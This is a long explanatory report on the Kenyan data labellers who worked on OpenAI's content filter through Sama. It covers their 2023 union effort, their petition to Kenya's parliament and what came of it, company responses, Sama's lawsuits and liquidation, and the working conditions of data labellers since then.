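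OpenAI's account of these events is also unclear. Its spokesperson told Kantrowitz that when OpenAI asked about working conditions, Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation. OpenAI's statement to the podcast seems to mean that it asked in February 2022, almost a year before Sama announced any such exit. Sama may have told OpenAI about its plan before making it public, or OpenAI may have confused the cancellation of its own project with the later announcement. OpenAI did not mention the images in the statement that Kantrowitz published.

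## What did Mathenge ask for afterwards, and what came of it?

On 1 May 2023, Mathenge and more than 150 other moderators and data labellers met in Nairobi and voted to register a trade union. They had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT for outsourcing companies such as Sama and Majorel. Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns to "make tech fair", helped arrange the meeting. Daniel Motaung, whose attempt to organise Sama's Facebook moderators had failed in 2019, encouraged the workers to try again.

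In a statement published by Africa Solutions Media Hub (2023), Mathenge complained that people had treated AI workers like him as "different and less than moderators", although their work was just as important and also dangerous. This may be why he calls himself a moderator even though his team labelled text. According to his biography, he wanted the union to be an umbrella body for moderators and other technology workers across Africa.

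### Was the union ever registered?

The headline of Musau (2023), *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise*, was premature, because the workers had only resolved to register a union. That October, the Thomson Reuters Foundation published *Mental trauma* on its site Context. In it, organisers said the union, now called the African Content Moderators Union, had around 400 members. But Motaung said that registration was taking a long time and that workers were afraid of losing their jobs. Mathenge said some had joined in secret. "If they lose this job, it's tough to find another one," he said.

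There is no public sign that the union has completed its registration since then, or that any employer has agreed to bargain with it. AlgorithmWatch describes Kenyan moderators as only "beginning to establish" organisations of this kind. The union does function as a campaign group. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) lists a five-person committee with a secretary and a treasurer, with Mathenge as administrator and Okinyi as training coordinator.

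Sama told Context that it supported its employees' right to unionise and had "applauded the news" of the union. This support committed Sama to very little, because by its own account its last moderation contract had ended a month before the vote, and it had no moderators left to bargain with.

TIME put Mathenge on its 2023 list of influential people in AI for helping to organise the union, according to Context. The same article says he had worked for Facebook alongside Motaung and then on ChatGPT at Majorel. That can't be right, because Motaung was organising at Sama in 2019, two years before Mathenge applied there, and Sama, not Majorel, had the OpenAI contracts.

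Mathenge does seem to have worked for Majorel at some point, which may explain the mistake. Pidoux and colleagues, who include Mathenge himself, say that Majorel employed him for three months in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the two years at Sama in his biography, so he may have left Sama sooner than it implies. Either way, he probably had paid work after the OpenAI project ended. The paper also says that all five committee members see the end of their contracts as part of a pattern of retaliation for their advocacy. It gives some details for three of them, but none for Mathenge or Okinyi.

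The two men also belong to Techworker Community Africa, which Mathenge co-founded, and they list it alongside the union as an affiliation on the paper.

### What the petition asked for

In July 2023, Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the workers who had labelled text for OpenAI. They complained of poor pay, little warning about the material, a lack of psychological support and the sudden end of the contract. Foxglove backed them, as did Mercy Mutemi, a Nairobi lawyer already advising the moderators on their union. She urged lawmakers to investigate "Kenya's content moderation offices" immediately.

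Citizen Digital refers to the papers as court documents, but the four men were not suing anyone. Nairobi News reported that they had yet to take Sama or OpenAI to court, and quoted them as saying that their efforts to resolve the matter with "the concerned parties" had failed. They asked parliament to:

- investigate working conditions at Sama and at other companies doing outsourced work for firms such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI;
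- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young Kenyans in these jobs;
- recommend withdrawing the licences of companies that contributed to exploitation;
- pass a law regulating the outsourcing of harmful technology work;
- amend the Employment Act 2007 to protect outsourced workers;
- amend occupational health law so that exposure to harmful content counts as a workplace hazard.

The reported requests don't include compensation for the petitioners. ITWeb Africa quotes their legal argument that Kenya's constitution already protects people from this kind of exploitation and that employment and health law should be brought into line with it.

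The hazard amendment is the most specific of these requests, and the government has partly accepted the reasoning for it. In May 2024 Musa Nyandusi, the Ministry of Labour's secretary for occupational safety and health, told The Standard that the government had recognised some loopholes in its policy, but he did not promise to close them.

### The replies from OpenAI

OpenAI replied to the petition by praising the annotators and describing annotation as one of the ways it collects "human feedback" to make its models safer. The spokesperson was talking about annotation in general, but the wording could easily add to the confusion between filter training and RLHF. ITWeb Africa noted that the company had offered no solution. OpenAI declined to respond when The Standard approached it ten months later.

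Three weeks before the petition, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered written questions that followed his testimony to the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked how AI systems should "respect, acknowledge, and compensate the labor of individuals" whose work trains them. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied by discussing writers, artists and composers. None of his written answers mentions Kenya, Sama or data labellers.

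The omission is less striking in context, because Blumenthal had introduced his question by talking about artists, experts, journalists and scientists. But Altman also came close to the subject in two other answers. He told one senator that ChatGPT's training data included "data from human trainers", without explaining who they were. He told another that OpenAI trains its systems to refuse to produce hateful, violent or adult content, but did not mention the people who read such content for the company.

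### Mathenge on why he petitioned

Mathenge gave his own reasons in The Standard's May 2024 article. He said it was good to bring in investors to reduce youth unemployment, but that people also needed decent working conditions. With both, he said, workers would have "no reason to fight".

He also described his own distress, which he had hardly done in earlier interviews. When he came home and saw children running around, he remembered what he had read and wondered, "what if this content was about these children". Okinyi had said something similar about his stepdaughter.

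In the same interview, he said the target had been 250 to 350 "pages" of content a day, much of it long. This is higher than the 150 to 250 passages that three employees had given Perrigo. He was speaking more than two years after the work ended. He may have been using "pages" to mean passages, because 350 full pages would be almost impossible to read in a nine-hour shift, let alone label.

### What parliament did

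Parliament has no recorded response to the petition. The *Petitions Tracker 2026* of Kenya's National Assembly has 102 entries from November 2022 to March 2026, but none is for the ChatGPT workers' petition. The petition is also absent from the April to August 2023 entries in Mzalendo's *Public Petitions*, an independent record of parliament's work.

Probably nobody presented the workers' petition to the House. Every entry in the official list says which member or Speaker presented the petition and when. The committee then usually has about three months to report, so if someone had presented this one in July 2023, a report would have been due that October. The list also skips some numbers, such as 37, 38, 39 and 42 for 2023. The workers' petition may have received one of these numbers and gone no further, but that is a guess.

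The House has acted on other petitions about technology and work. A businessman's petition to ban TikTok reached the House in August 2023, a month after the ChatGPT workers filed theirs. The committee reported on it in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026. Motorcycle riders who work through ride-hailing apps asked for legal recognition in September 2024, and the House adopted a motion on their petition less than seven months later.

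Adar (2024) reports in *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity* that members of the National Assembly's communications committee toured Sama's Nairobi office in April 2024. The visit was not an investigation. The chairman, John Kiarie, said the committee was "impressed by Sama's data labelling, annotation, and curation work" and promised laws that would help such companies expand across the country. A different committee handles most public petitions, so Kiarie's group may not have seen the workers' complaints. But the visit suggests that the politicians mainly wanted jobs from the industry.

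### The documentary and later statements

Mathenge set out his views most fully in the text accompanying his 2024 documentary. He interviewed three former Sama workers, including Okinyi, with help from researchers from the Data Workers' Inquiry. He writes that people overlook that "without us, there is no AI". He argues that workers in the Global South do the labour, while billions in profits go to the Global North and the workers are "used and dumped".

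The first claim is well supported for the kind of filter his team helped to train. OpenAI's published results improved most when its researchers added real passages that people had labelled. It is harder to say whether the claim holds for AI as a whole, because systems vary widely in how much of their training depends on human labels.

Mathenge's demands are broader than the petition's and mostly aimed at companies. He wants them to pay living wages, publish clear pay structures and add incentives for good performance. He also asks for fair recruitment, training, chances of promotion and common standards across the industry, and says unions "can and should play an important role". He doesn't say how much a living wage would be. His call for performance incentives is a little surprising, because Sama already paid commission partly for speed and he later complained about its targets. Presumably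 he objects to how high the targets were, not to bonuses themselves.

Mathenge seems to have said little in his own name since then. The main recent publication with his name on it is the paper by Pidoux and colleagues, which came out of a project that the union and a Swiss non-profit ran from August 2024 to March 2025. Pidoux and colleagues write that data workers are contesting their working conditions but don't reject the work itself. This fits what Mathenge told Kantrowitz about being proud of his team, but the paper has eight authors and doesn't attribute the argument to him.

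### What happened to Sama

Unlike the OpenAI petitioners, Sama's former Facebook moderators took their complaints to court. Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, alleging exploitation and union-busting. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but lost its appeal in September 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In February 2026 the employment court postponed a ruling, which delayed progress towards a trial.

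A separate group of 184 moderators sued in March 2023 over their dismissal. They agreed to mediation with Meta that August, but the dispute was still in court a year later, when the Court of Appeal ruled that their case could also go ahead. Thirty former moderators are making a further claim for 3.6 billion shillings against Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The wider dispute was still in the news on 17 November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

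By then Sama was closing down. Meta had ended its contract that April, and Sama announced that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work there. The cuts equalled nearly a third of the 3,400 staff Adar had reported two years earlier.

In early March, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Sama's labellers were viewing uncensored footage from Meta's camera glasses, some of it highly sensitive or violent (Koebler, 2026, *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'*). The redundancies followed about six weeks later, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

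On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. Sama had told its creditors this in a letter, seen by TIME, that cited lawsuits. The known cases against Sama concern its work for Meta, and there is no report that Mathenge or his co-petitioners ever sued.

### Have conditions improved?

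There is little evidence that they have. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 companies doing this kind of work across 43 African countries, and surveyed 81 workers. They found short contracts, pay below national averages and routine overwork. The results show that the complaints extend well beyond Sama, but the sample is small. The union also helped design the questions for its own campaigning, so workers with grievances may have been more likely to take part.

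Koebler visited Nairobi in January 2026 and describes a workforce that often earns "just a few dollars a day". An agent on the OpenAI project who earned $240 a month made about $11 per shift. Many labellers now work from home and are paid by the task, so these figures don't prove that pay has fallen. One of these labellers, Michael Geoffrey Asia, said the rate was $0.01 per task. Asia had previously earned about $240 a month at Sama on projects for Meta, the same as the OpenAI agents. He took that job after graduating during the pandemic, so his pay there doesn't show what Sama paid in 2026.

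Asia's account of the work also resembles those of Mathenge's colleagues. Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography for another company and developed insomnia and PTSD. He eventually got counselling through the hospital treating his child for cancer, not through an employer. AlgorithmWatch adds that moderators can lose pay for missing their targets even when the material is hard to judge.

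More workers are organising, though. Asia is secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which had 870 members when Koebler met him, about twice what the moderators' union claimed in 2023. The association wants better pay, mental health care, and an end to the non-disclosure agreements that stop workers talking about their jobs. Mutemi told Koebler that Kenyan law doesn't recognise these agreements, but that workers still feel bound by them. In April 2025, moderators from nine countries met in Nairobi to launch a global alliance of unions, according to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025).

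Changes to the law have been less encouraging for the petitioners. In 2025, a group of tech workers went to the High Court to challenge what appears to be the bill described in TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, although that bill might sound like what the petitioners asked for. Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, reports that the workers argued the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally, after heavy lobbying by technology companies and their outsourcing partners, in response to the case against Meta and Sama. Mutemi sees similar pressure in Kenya's trade talks with the United States, which she says are heading towards legal immunity for the big technology companies.
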